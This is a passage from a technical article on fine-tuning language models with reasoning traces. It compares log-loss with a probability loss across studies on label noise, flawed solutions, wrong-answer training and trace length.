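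The cancellation needs many examples, though, and fine-tuning data usually has only one or a few solutions per problem. *Don't Force the Fit*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports that low-probability tokens in reasoning demonstrations often reflect style or one particular way of writing the solution, and that reducing their influence improved results on reasoning benchmarks. If so, much of the log-loss gradient in a short run comes from the wording of the solutions.

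### False steps behind correct answers

The best measurements of false steps come from *ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They collected solutions from twelve open models and asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the earliest error, if any, in each. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing an error rose steeply with the difficulty of the problems.

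| Source of the problems | Solutions with correct answers | Share with an error |
|---|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 51.8% |

The annotators counted missing conditions and justifications as errors, along with wrong calculations and invalid deductions, so some solutions counted as wrong may contain no false token. But Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30 percent of all solutions because three annotators could not agree on them. Annotators agreed less often on flawed solutions. On Omni-MATH, the first three agreed on 80 percent of the solutions finally judged correct and 48 percent of those judged wrong. The discarded solutions were therefore probably more likely than average to contain errors, and the true error rates may be higher.

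These are percentages of solutions, but the losses are computed on tokens. Omni-MATH solutions had about eight steps on average. If each step had the same independent chance of error, a 52 percent chance of at least one error would mean an error in about 9 percent of steps. For MATH, the same calculation gives about 3 percent. A step usually has dozens of tokens, and an error may involve only one or two of them, so the rate per token is probably well below 1 percent even on olympiad problems. This estimate counts only the tokens that introduce an error. When valid algebra follows a wrong number, it's debatable whether the later tokens are also wrong, which is why Zheng and colleagues marked only the earliest error.

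The models in that study date from 2024 and wrote short solutions. Current teachers make fewer mistakes on the same problems, but developers also give them harder problems, so these rates may not apply today.

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller check by hand, of ten solutions with correct answers from a Gemma model and ten from a Qwen model. The researchers judged four of the Gemma solutions and two of the Qwen solutions to be fundamentally flawed. One solution counts the ways to choose four courses from six if English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. It counts the same three combinations under three different headings and adds 3 + 3 + 3 to get 9, which is the right answer. A loss that gives little weight to unlikely tokens would probably do nothing about an error like this, because no single number looks odd and each sentence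 is fluent and easy to predict.

### Losses designed for wrong labels

Image classification researchers studied the probability loss as a remedy for wrong labels long before anyone applied it to reasoning traces, and called it mean absolute error. It adds up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and a target of 1 for the given label and 0 for the rest. If the model assigns probability p to the given label, that label contributes 1 − p and the others together contribute another 1 − p. The total is 2 − 2p, which is the probability loss up to a constant and a factor of two.

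Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that such a loss tolerates wrong labels. They call a loss symmetric if its values over all possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the model predicts. For mean absolute error the sum is always 2k − 2. Now suppose that a fraction η of the labels is wrong, with the wrong labels spread evenly over the other k − 1 classes. If R is the expected loss with clean labels, the expected loss with noisy ones is

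$$(1-\eta)\,R+\frac{\eta}{k-1}\,(C-R)\;=\;\frac{C\eta}{k-1}+\Big(1-\frac{\eta k}{k-1}\Big)R .$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The factor in front of R is positive when η is below (k − 1)/k, so the model that minimises the loss on noisy labels also minimises it on clean ones. With ten classes, this holds when fewer than 90 percent of the labels are wrong. For log-loss, the sum over labels depends on the prediction and has no upper limit, so the proof fails.

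The theorem is a weaker argument against log-loss than it seems. As with the three-token blank, a model trained with log-loss that can match any distribution still ranks the correct label first as long as that label is the most common one. If the noise is spread evenly over the wrong labels, this holds up to the same noise limit as in the theorem, (k − 1)/k. The advantage of a symmetric loss is that its guarantee holds for any family of models, including those too restricted to match the proportions of the noisy labels.

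In practice, a large network can also memorise individual wrong labels. Ghosh and colleagues changed 60 percent of the labels on a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 99.4 to 58.9 percent with log-loss, and from 99.2 to 98.0 percent with mean absolute error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy fell from 78.1 percent to 30.8 percent with log-loss and 53.3 percent with mean absolute error. They warned that networks train slowly with mean absolute error.

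*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) showed how slowly networks learn with mean absolute error. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes, log-loss reached 39.9 percent accuracy on clean labels after seven passes over the data. The best accuracy with mean absolute error in two thousand passes was 38.3 percent. Zhang and Sabuncu attributed this to mean absolute error treating every example equally. *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019) corrected that explanation by showing that mean absolute error gives most weight to examples with a probability p near 0.5, because its gradient is proportional to p(1 − p). A network with random parameters gives each of a hundred classes a probability of about 0.01, where that gradient is almost zero.

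Zhang and Sabuncu used their power family with a = 0.7 to get some of both benefits. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 with two kinds of wrong labels. "Shifted" means that each wrong label is the class listed after the correct one.

| Loss | 20% wrong, evenly spread | 60% wrong, evenly spread | 40% wrong, shifted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Log-loss | 58.7 | 37.4 | 42.7 |
| Power loss, a = 0.7 | 66.8 | 53.2 | 47.2 |
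| Mean absolute error | 15.8 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| Log-loss with known noise rates | 63.2 | 44.6 | 70.8 |

The method in the last row keeps log-loss but applies it to the model's probabilities for the observed labels, calculated from its probabilities for the true labels and the rate at which each true label turns into each wrong one. When errors are systematic and their pattern is known, this method does much better than the robust losses. On CIFAR-10, with 40 percent of certain labels swapped for lookalikes such as cat for dog, the power loss did worse than even plain log-loss, at 76.7 against 80.1 percent.

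This matters for reasoning because a teacher's mistakes are rarely spread evenly over the vocabulary. The false product is much more likely to be "13" than an unrelated word, and a misremembered formula will be wrong the same way each time. Nobody has a table of these error rates for a language model's vocabulary, so the corrected log-loss is hard to apply to traces.

Pretraining removes the main practical obstacle to using the probability loss. A base model that already gives most tokens of a maths solution a high probability doesn't start on the flat part of the loss, where an untrained image classifier starts. On the letter puzzles, the model did start on the flat part, and the probability loss failed again.

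### The theorem about the first moment of training

Li and colleagues support their continuum with a theorem that compares the probability loss with log-loss at the start of training. They assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and measure how fast each loss initially raises the model's chance of sampling the correct token. According to the main text, the probability loss raises it faster for a strong model, and log-loss raises it faster for a weak one. The full version in the appendix also requires "an appropriate choice of label noise".

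The calculation is short enough to do directly. At one position in a text, let p_r be the model's probability for the right token and p_y its probability for the token in the training data. Let S be the sum of the squares of all the model's probabilities. If the training token is right, the probability of the right token rises at the rate

$$s\,p_r\,\big(1-2p_r+S\big),$$

and if the training token is wrong, it changes at the rate

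$$-\,s\,p_r\,\big(p_r+p_y-S\big).$$

The factor s is 1 for log-loss and p_y for the probability loss. With a right token, log-loss is always faster, because the bracket is positive and p_y is less than 1. So in the theorem's setup, log-loss is faster on clean labels for both strong and weak models.

A strong model might assign probability 0.8 to the right token, 0.1 to a wrong token and 0.1 to one other token, so that S = 0.66. Under log-loss, a right label raises the right token's probability at a rate of 0.048, and a wrong label lowers it at 0.192. Under the probability loss, these rates are 0.0384 and 0.0192. The table below shows the average rate for different shares of wrong labels.

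| Share of wrong labels | Log-loss | Probability loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| 5.3% | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 10% | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.027 |
| 67% | −0.112 | 0 |

The two losses perform equally well when about 5 percent of labels are wrong. When more than 20 percent are wrong, log-loss makes this model worse, while the probability loss still improves it until two-thirds are wrong. Two-thirds is also the limit in Ghosh and colleagues' theorem for three labels.

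For the weak model, Li and colleagues assume equal probabilities for all tokens. Log-loss then does better than the probability loss until 90 percent of the labels are wrong with a vocabulary of ten tokens, or 99.999 percent with a vocabulary of a hundred thousand. If the model instead puts most of its probability on a wrong token, log-loss does better however many labels are wrong. Suppose the model gives 0.05 to the right token, 0.05 to the wrong label and 0.9 to a third token. Even training on the wrong label raises the right token's probability, because it takes probability away from the third token, and log-loss does this faster. The probability loss therefore does better only when the model has a good prior and enough of the labels are wrong.

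Each simplification in the theorem affects how far this reaches:

- **One right token.** The theorem treats the truth as a single token at every position. If that token is "First" and the solution has "Altogether", the calculation counts a perfectly good opening as a wrong label. With this way of counting, 5 percent is easy to exceed in ordinary prose. If only false steps count, the estimates from *ProcessBench* put the average rate well below it.
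- **Equalised features.** Li and colleagues assume that changing one token's score leaves the others' scores alone, and they ignore the effect of training at one position on predictions at another. In a real model, all positions share parameters. That sharing is how a quirk of wording could damage better behaviour elsewhere, so the theorem leaves out what may be the probability loss's main advantage.
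- **Equal step size.** Gradients are smaller under the probability loss, which counts against it here. Increase its step by a quarter in the example, and it matches log-loss on clean labels and beats it at any noise rate above zero. In the weak case with ten tokens, a step ten times larger makes the two losses identical.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the AdamW optimiser removes much of the difference in step size. The weak half of the theorem consists only of that difference, so it can't by itself explain why the probability loss failed on the letter puzzles under AdamW. A likelier reason is that token probabilities in the puzzles were uneven, so the few easy tokens supplied most of the gradient.

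The theorem as written also doesn't cover the probability loss and log-loss, the pair that Li and colleagues offer as its main example. One of its conditions bounds p(f₂′ − f₁′), where f₁ and f₂ are the two losses. For this pair, the expression equals −(1 − p). The theorem requires the expression's largest absolute value for p below 0.55 to be less than ten times its smallest absolute value for p between 0.55 and 0.95. Those values are 1 and 0.05, so the condition fails, because 1 is not less than 0.5. The conclusion can still hold for this pair, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and the direct calculation doesn't use it.

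### Leaving out the unlikely tokens

If unlikely tokens cause the harm, a developer could keep log-loss and drop those tokens. Zhang and Sabuncu had already tried dropping unlikely labels in image data, using a version of their loss that is constant, and so has no gradient, whenever the label's probability is below 0.5. With an untrained network, this rule would discard nearly all the data, so they first trained on everything for 40 or 80 passes, a stage that a pretrained model can skip.

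Li and colleagues trained their maths models with log-loss only on tokens with a probability of at least 0.2. The table shows average accuracy on the five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Log-loss, all tokens | Log-loss, p ≥ 0.2 | Probability loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.49 | 10.33 | 10.56 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11.10 | 18.65 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |

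The cut-off gives nearly all of the gain that the probability loss gives, and a larger gain on the last model. On this data, the harm evidently comes from the large weight the logarithm puts on a small group of tokens, not from the logarithm itself.

They then varied the cut-off for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ranking the training tokens by their probability under the base model. Most of the damage from log-loss came from the least likely tenth of tokens. Training only on unlikely tokens lowered accuracy sharply with every loss they tried.

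It would be easy to conclude that the least likely tenth is full of mistakes, but the rates of false steps don't support this. If fewer than 1 percent of tokens are false, then false tokens make up less than a tenth of that group even if every one of them falls into it. The rest must be wordings, habits and correct steps that the model did not expect. (NuminaMath solutions may have a different error rate from those in *ProcessBench*, but it would have to be many times higher to change this.)

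Another result from the same experiment is also evidence against mistakes as the explanation. With all three losses, accuracy was highest when training used only the most likely tenth of tokens. These tokens presumably have probabilities close to 1, so the model can learn hardly anything about mathematics from them. Training on them mainly raises the probability of what the model already predicts, which helps at temperature 1, the setting used in these maths tests.

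### Wrong labels added on purpose

OpenBookQA gives the clearest case of noise determining which loss performs better. Each question has one short answer, so arbitrary wording has little effect. Li and colleagues trained for one pass on about 5,000 questions, first with the original labels and then with some labels changed.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Labels | Log-loss | Probability loss |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
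| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | original | 95.0 | 93.4 |
| | | some wrong | 27.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81 | original | 91.0 | 86.2 |
| | | some wrong | 27.2 | 85.0 |

With wrong labels, the accuracy of the log-loss models falls to about 25 percent, the level of guessing on four-way questions, while the probability-loss models lose less than two points.

Li and colleagues describe the change as "small amounts of label noise" and give no rate, but the results are hard to reconcile with a small one. If 10 percent of labels were wrong and the errors were evenly spread, the right answer would still be by far the most common label, and a model trained with log-loss should still choose it. About three-quarters of the labels would have to be wrong to reduce such a model to guessing. If the model sampled its answers instead of giving its top choice, 27 percent accuracy would also suggest that about 73 percent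 of labels were wrong. Other explanations are possible, such as errors that all favoured one option, or a training run that went wrong for some other reason. The test shows that the probability loss can withstand wrong labels that ruin a log-loss model, but someone would have to repeat it at a stated noise rate to find out whether a little noise is enough.

Changing only the labels reversed the result, but Li and colleagues' main experiments vary prior strength and noise together. The maths solutions combine a strong prior with long, uneven text, while the letter puzzles combine a weak prior with answers that are exactly right because a program generated them. Separating the two effects requires all four combinations of strong or weak prior and clean or noisy labels. On OpenBookQA, where the prior is strong, log-loss wins narrowly with clean labels and loses badly with noisy ones. The puzzles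 cover a weak prior with clean labels. The missing combination is a weak prior with deliberately noisy labels, for which the theorem predicts that log-loss wins.

### Training on solutions with wrong answers

Training on solutions that fail the answer check is a more direct way to find out how much false steps matter, and Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had Qwen3-4B, with its long-reasoning mode off, write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, and sorted them into 22,222 with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then trained several base models on one set or the other, with log-loss and with the probability loss.

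On maths benchmarks, the models trained only on wrong answers reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and improved on the base model by 94.7 percent as much. They also got better at the problems in their training set. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with log-loss on only wrong answers to these problems, went from 13.1 to 34.6 percent correct on them, compared with 36.4 percent after training on correct answers.

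Yu, Liang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the teacher's working habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping a derivation going, and adds few facts. As further evidence, they trained two larger models only on problems they already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. The gains were close to those from 3,000 random problems.

However, the two sets of solutions are not matched. Problems that the teacher always solves appear only in the correct-answer set, and those it never solves appear only in the wrong-answer set. The wrong-answer set therefore contains harder problems, which may offset some of the harm from its errors. The experiment with scarce data has a similar weakness. Average accuracy rose from 20.4 to 26.4 percent when five times as many wrong solutions were added to 512 correct ones. But the larger set also meant six times as many training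 steps, because training made fifteen passes over the data in each case.

Chandra and colleagues had found a related result on smaller models trained with log-loss. They compared training on human-written solutions, on Gemma-2-27B solutions with correct answers, and on Gemma-2-27B solutions with wrong answers, and recorded the highest accuracy reached during training. These are the figures for Gemma-2-2B, in percent.

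| Task | Human-written | Model-written, wrong answer | Model-written, correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MBPP (programming) | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | – | 16 | 36 |

Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target number, is the exception to the pattern. Training on correct solutions produced more than twice the score of training on wrong ones. The game is mostly a matter of trying combinations until one hits the target. In a wrong solution, the search ends on a combination that misses, so the error probably damages the habit the model needs to learn.

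Chandra and colleagues also asked the larger model for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and trained on mixtures of these and correct ones. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 23 percent with no flawed solutions to 18 percent when a quarter were flawed, 14 percent when half were, 12 percent when three-quarters were and 8 percent when all were. The untrained model scored 12 percent. Training on ordinary wrong-answer solutions gave 19 percent, so they were about as harmful as a mixture with one thoroughly flawed solution in five.

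### How harmful the false steps are

These experiments suggest that most wrong-answer solutions contain a lot of sound reasoning and a few slips. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) supports this with a different method. It stopped a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at intermediate points in its wrong responses and estimated how often the model would then answer correctly. In a fair number of these responses, there was a point at which the model was still likely to give the right answer.

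The kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Alex Havrilla and Maia Iyer, who found that language models tolerate many isolated miscalculations in their training data but suffer from even a few errors that corrupt every later step. Checking answers removes most solutions with errors that spread, because those errors usually make the answer wrong. The errors that remain are mostly slips that the solution later corrects or never uses, like the "13", but some are invalid arguments that happen to reach the right number. The invalid arguments are more worrying. A model could learn from them to reach 9 by double-counting, and none of these experiments would detect this because they score only final answers.

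Wrong-answer solutions did not hurt log-loss models more than probability-loss models, although they should have if protection from false steps were the main benefit of the probability loss. On general, science and programming tests, switching from correct to wrong answers changed the average scores of the two smallest Qwen3 models by +0.4 and +1.6 points with log-loss, and by −0.9 and −1.0 with the probability loss. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no sign that log-loss is more fragile. This fits the threshold calculation, because even a solution with a wrong answer consists mostly of right tokens, so its noise rate per token is far below that of a one-word answer with a changed label.

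Arbitrary wording may reduce accuracy more than false steps. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human-written MATH solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details. Training on the paraphrases with log-loss raised accuracy from 17 to 20 percent for Gemma-2-2B and from 30 to 37 percent for Gemma-2-9B. The 9B model gained 7 points from this rewording of correct solutions, but only 2 from training on the larger model's correct answers rather than its wrong ones. The paraphrases were only slightly easier for the base model to predict, so they may also have helped in other ways, such as by being more explicit. Still, a developer whose data contains too many unexpected tokens can rewrite the data and keep using log-loss.

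## Traces thousands of tokens long

Most solutions in the experiments so far were a few hundred tokens long, but traces from reasoning models run to thousands. A model trained only on its teacher's text must continue its own text when it answers a question. One odd token can lead it into a passage unlike anything in its training data, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. If it has a one in a thousand chance of leaving the teacher's path at each token, it will follow a 6,000-token trace to the end only 0.25 percent of the time.

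Imitation learning, the field that trains robots and game-playing programs to copy an expert's actions, has a standard bound on how far an imitator can fall short of the expert. If each attempt is scored between 0 and 1, and the imitator disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's steps, the imitator's average score can be as much as Hε below the expert's, where H is the horizon, or number of steps. If no better bound were possible, developers would need more traces as the traces got longer.

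### A guarantee without a length factor

Foster and colleagues proved that log-loss can avoid the factor H. They measure how far a model is from the teacher by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_y\big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\big)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all possible whole traces y. It is 0 when the two distributions are equal and 2 when they have no trace in common. Let Π be a finite class of models that contains the distribution P\* of the training data, and let π̂ be the model in Π with the lowest log-loss on n independent traces. With probability at least 1 − δ,

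$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi},P^*)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million models, 10,000 traces and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0034, whether the traces have ten tokens or ten thousand.

A short proof shows why the bound doesn't depend on trace length. For any model π, the expected value of √(P_π(y)/P\*(y)) over a training trace y is Σ √(P_π(y)P\*(y)), which equals 1 − D²/2, where D is the model's distance from P\*. The product of these ratios over n independent traces therefore has expected value at most exp(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality and a union bound over the class Π, with probability at least 1 − δ, no model in the class has a product above (|Π|/δ) exp(−nD²/2). The product for π̂ is at least 1, because π̂ assigns the data at least as much probability as P\* does. Rearranging gives the bound D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n for π̂.

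The proof treats each trace as a single outcome, so it does not depend on the number of tokens. It can do this because the log-losses of the tokens add up to the log-loss of the whole trace. The logarithm is the only continuous loss with this property, up to a constant factor. The proof is the classical maximum-likelihood argument applied to whole traces, and its main premise is still that the model is well specified.

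The distance also limits how much worse the model's answers can be than the teacher's. For any score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the model's average is at most D_H below the teacher's. In the example, D_H is 0.058, or about six percentage points. The guarantee is stronger for answer-checked data, because every trace with a wrong answer has zero probability under P\* and so adds its full probability under the model to the squared distance. The model's rate of wrong answers therefore cannot exceed D_H², which is 0.34 percent here.

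Other losses don't have this general guarantee. For the indicator loss, which counts wrong tokens, the usual analysis bounds the average error per token and then multiplies by H. Foster and colleagues note that the bound on the average error cannot be improved, even when the class contains only two models. They note that the same is true of square loss, hinge loss and absolute loss (which is equivalent to the probability loss for token probabilities).

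Minimising the indicator loss exactly works as well as log-loss in one case, when the teacher and every model in the class are deterministic and one of the models matches the teacher exactly. Foster and colleagues add that if the minimisation is only approximate, the factor H returns for the indicator loss, while log-loss keeps its guarantee. Part of this difference arises because they measure the leftover error per token for the indicator loss and per trace for log-loss. With the same leftover error at every token, H would return for both.

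Real teachers vary their solutions, but the minimum of the probability loss puts all the probability on the most common token, so the model doesn't approach the teacher's distribution even with unlimited data. If the most common token has probability 0.9 at each of 20 decisions, the squared distance between the two distributions at that minimum is 1.3. At 100 decisions it is 1.99, close to the maximum. The answers may still be right, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything about them.

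The guarantee for log-loss requires that log |Π| not grow with length. A language model uses the same parameters at every position, which helps meet this condition, but a longer task may need a more complex model. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not make the imitator noticeably worse in a walking simulator or an Atari game. But when a small language model had to close sequences of brackets correctly, its error rose with length, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex network. Squared error also did about as well as log-loss in the walking simulator and in a simple driving game, so the theoretical advantage of log-loss over other losses was hard to see in practice.

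### A student that cannot match its teacher

Strictly speaking, answer-checked data always violates the assumption that the model is well specified, because filtering gives wrong answers zero probability and a language model gives every token at least a little. This mismatch is fairly harmless. If a student could match the unfiltered teacher exactly, and the teacher's pass rate were 80 percent, the squared distance to the filtered data would be 2 − 2√0.8, or 0.21, regardless of trace length. The problem is more serious when a small student cannot reproduce a large teacher's distribution at all.

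Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that in this case log-loss can select a model whose squared distance from the teacher is of order ε²H, up to the maximum, even when the class contains a model at squared distance ε². More data does not help, because the error comes from what the loss measures.

For example, suppose a teacher writes one fixed solution to each problem, and the class contains only two students. Student A copies the teacher perfectly on 99 percent of problems, but on the rest it gives each token of the solution a probability of 0.1. Student B copies everything perfectly except one decisive token per solution, which it gives a probability of 0.5, and it gets the answer wrong whenever it misses that token.

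| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers | at most 1% | 50% |
| Squared Hellinger distance to the teacher | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Average log-loss per trace, above the teacher's | 0.023 × H | 0.69 |
| Average probability loss per trace, above the teacher's | 0.009 × H | 0.50 |

Student A is far better, but its loss grows with the length of the trace and Student B's does not. Above 30 tokens, B has the lower log-loss. Switching to the probability loss only moves the crossover to about 55 tokens. Any loss that depends only on the observed token's probability, and is higher at 0.1 than at 1, will favour B at some length. (A real network has many settings between these two, and could fix both faults if it had the capacity.)

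Rohatgi and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Their approximation ratio is the selected model's squared distance from the teacher, given unlimited data, divided by that of the best model in the class. For log-loss the ratio is roughly H log W, where H is the trace length in tokens and W is the largest factor by which the teacher's probability for a token can exceed a student's. If a student gives zero probability to a token the teacher writes, W is infinite and log-loss can fail completely. When the teacher's token probabilities are available, mixing a small share of them into the student's inside the logarithm removes the dependence on W but not the factor H. They also show that for some problems every loss summed over tokens has a ratio of at least order H.

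Avoiding the factor requires a method that judges whole traces. Rohatgi and colleagues use one from statistics called the ρ-estimator, which compares two models by the ratio x of the probabilities they give to a complete trace and passes that ratio through

$$\tau(x)=\frac{1-\sqrt{x}}{1+\sqrt{x}}.$$

This function stays between −1 and 1, so a trace that a model predicts very badly counts as at most 1, however long it is. In the example, comparing A with B gives about −0.17 on 99 percent of problems and +1 on the rest. The average is −0.16. Lower is better, so the method selects A at any trace length.

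The ρ-estimator is hard to compute because it has to find the model that does best against its strongest competitor, and the calculation can't be split into separate tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues also studied a simplified language model in which training adjusts only a final linear layer. Log-loss is convex for this model and easy to minimise. But under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the ratio constant, or even let it grow much more slowly than a power of H. This result doesn't rule out a ratio such as √H. For a vocabulary of two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns K tokens at a time and reduces the ratio to order H/K, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

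Changing the token loss cannot remove the problem in general, but it is less clear how much this matters for fine-tuning. The proof of the barrier for all token losses uses models with separate parameters for each position, unlike a transformer. It also uses a mismatch of 2⁻ᴴ between the best model and the teacher. At 20 tokens this is about a millionth, and twenty times that is still negligible. The result for log-loss alone covers larger mismatches. The hardness result assumes that the learner sees only the teacher's text, but a developer who runs an open teacher model can also record its token probabilities.

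The distance may also be too strict. It counts a different opening word as much as a different answer, and small differences add up. If a student differs from its teacher by a squared distance of only 0.002 at each of 1,000 tokens, the squared distance between whole traces is about 1.3, even if every answer is right. Rohatgi and colleagues describe their conclusions as worst-case, and they doubt that this notion of misspecification is the right one for language models. The theorems show that length can hurt any token loss when the student is too weak, but not which token loss a developer should use on long traces.

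### Short, medium and long traces

Yu, Liang and colleagues, whose work on wrong-answer solutions came up earlier, tested this by training four models with log-loss and with the probability loss on three maths datasets. The short solutions came from NuminaMath and averaged 426 tokens. Qwen3-4B generated the other two sets, with its long-reasoning mode off for the medium traces (1,337 tokens) and on for the long ones (9,062 tokens). Each table cell gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, first for log-loss and then for the probability loss.

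| Model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.1 | 45.6 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3 / 43.0 | 47.5 / 48.4 | 56.1 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 39.6 | 46.4 / 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3 / 21.8 | 29.2 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 23.3 |

The probability loss leads by 8 to 15 points on short solutions, as in the earlier NuminaMath experiments. On medium traces the two are almost level, and on long traces log-loss leads by 5 to 29 points. Every model trained with log-loss did best on the long traces. With the probability loss, three of the four models did 4 to 23 points worse on long traces than on medium ones, and the 14B model did about the same.

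Yu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different roles that unlikely tokens play in short and long solutions. In short solutions these tokens are rare and mostly noise, so a loss that neglects them does little harm. Long traces contain many expressions of doubt about a result, backtracks and changes of method, and the base model gives low probability to the words that begin them. A student that doesn't learn these words can't sustain a long argument. It must also learn when to stop. A 9,000-token trace has only one end marker. If the base model gives that marker a probability of 0.01, its gradient weight is a hundred times smaller under the probability loss than under log-loss.

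Answer lengths partly support this. After training on long traces with the probability loss, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 29,192 tokens per answer and Llama wrote 20,866, compared with 13,817 and 12,548 after log-loss. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged over 32,000 tokens, which suggests it rarely finished an answer.

The two Qwen3 models behaved differently. With the probability loss, the 4B model's answers were about half as long as with log-loss (6,176 tokens against 12,211), and the 14B model's were slightly shorter. The probability loss matched or beat log-loss on the easier MATH problems. It fell behind mainly on AIME, where the 14B model scored 14.6 percent against 33.1 with log-loss. Perhaps these models never learned to search at length. Neglecting unlikely tokens could produce this failure as well as rambling, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause of either.

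The datasets differed in more than length. The short solutions came from a different source than the other two sets, and the models made one pass over them instead of three. The comparison between medium and long traces is cleaner because the teacher and the problem collection stayed the same, but the style of reasoning also differed. Yu and colleagues also used the same learning rate for both losses, and the probability loss might have done better in a better-tuned run.

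Log-loss's better result on the long traces is more convincing because the models answered the maths problems at temperature 1, a setting that favours the sharper predictions of the probability loss. But the probability loss does not always collapse on long traces. When Wang, Gu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepSeek-R1 answers, the two losses tied. The safest reading is that the large advantage of the probability loss on short solutions does not carry over to long traces, and that on some models the probability loss fails badly there.

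### Which parts of a long trace need learning

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, provide more direct evidence that log-loss does teach the unlikely tokens Yu and colleagues had in mind. They used log-loss to train models on long, answer-checked traces for about 500,000 maths problems, then looked at which tokens still had a high loss. The most frequent were turning words such as "Perhaps", "Another", "Wait" and "Thus", rather than the numbers and symbols inside a calculation. In traces from DeepSeek-R1, a representative group of these words had an average loss of 3.54 before training and 1.53 after it, equivalent to a rise in typical probability from about 3 to 22 percent.

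A low log-loss on a dataset of reasoning traces is a poor sign of how useful the dataset is. Li, Xi and colleagues had two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, solve the same problems, then trained student models on the traces. The students reached a much lower training loss on the DeepSeek traces (0.2 to 0.3, against about 0.6) but did worse on tests. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 71.5 percent after training on DeepSeek traces and 76.3 percent after training on gpt-oss traces, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.5 and 50.5 percent respectively. Neither training for longer nor allowing longer answers closed the gap.

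They attribute the difference to how the teachers search. A third of the steps in the DeepSeek traces introduced a new idea, compared with 22.5 percent in the gpt-oss traces, and DeepSeek often moved on to another idea before working out the last one. Students copied this habit. Dropping the half of the DeepSeek traces with the most branching words raised Qwen3-8B's average from 57.4 to 59.6 percent, whereas dropping the longest fifth lowered it to 54.5. The student therefore benefited from long traces but not from constant changes of direction. A loss that depends only on one token's probability cannot make this distinction, because a useful "Wait" and a pointless one may be equally unlikely.

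A developer can also shorten the traces before training. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed the middle of each trace, about 20 percent of all tokens, and trained on the rest with ordinary log-loss.

| Model | Full trace | Middle removed | Beginning only | End only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.5 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 71.8 |
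| Qwen3-8B-Base | 65.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.0 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 |

The figures are averages over AIME 2024, MATH and a graduate-level science test. The gains from removing the middle are small enough that chance could explain some of them, but the cut clearly did no harm, so a student model can evidently learn to reason at length without copying every detour. Removing the end was worse than removing the middle for the two smaller models, and removing the beginning was worse still.

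### Eight passes over verified traces

The studies that made log-loss look weak mostly trained models for one pass on NuminaMath solutions. Ren and colleagues used plain log-loss under more favourable conditions. They trained for eight passes on 20,480 maths traces of up to 16,384 tokens, written by Qwen3-32B and checked for correct answers. Qwen3-14B-Base's score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7 to 66.0 percent.

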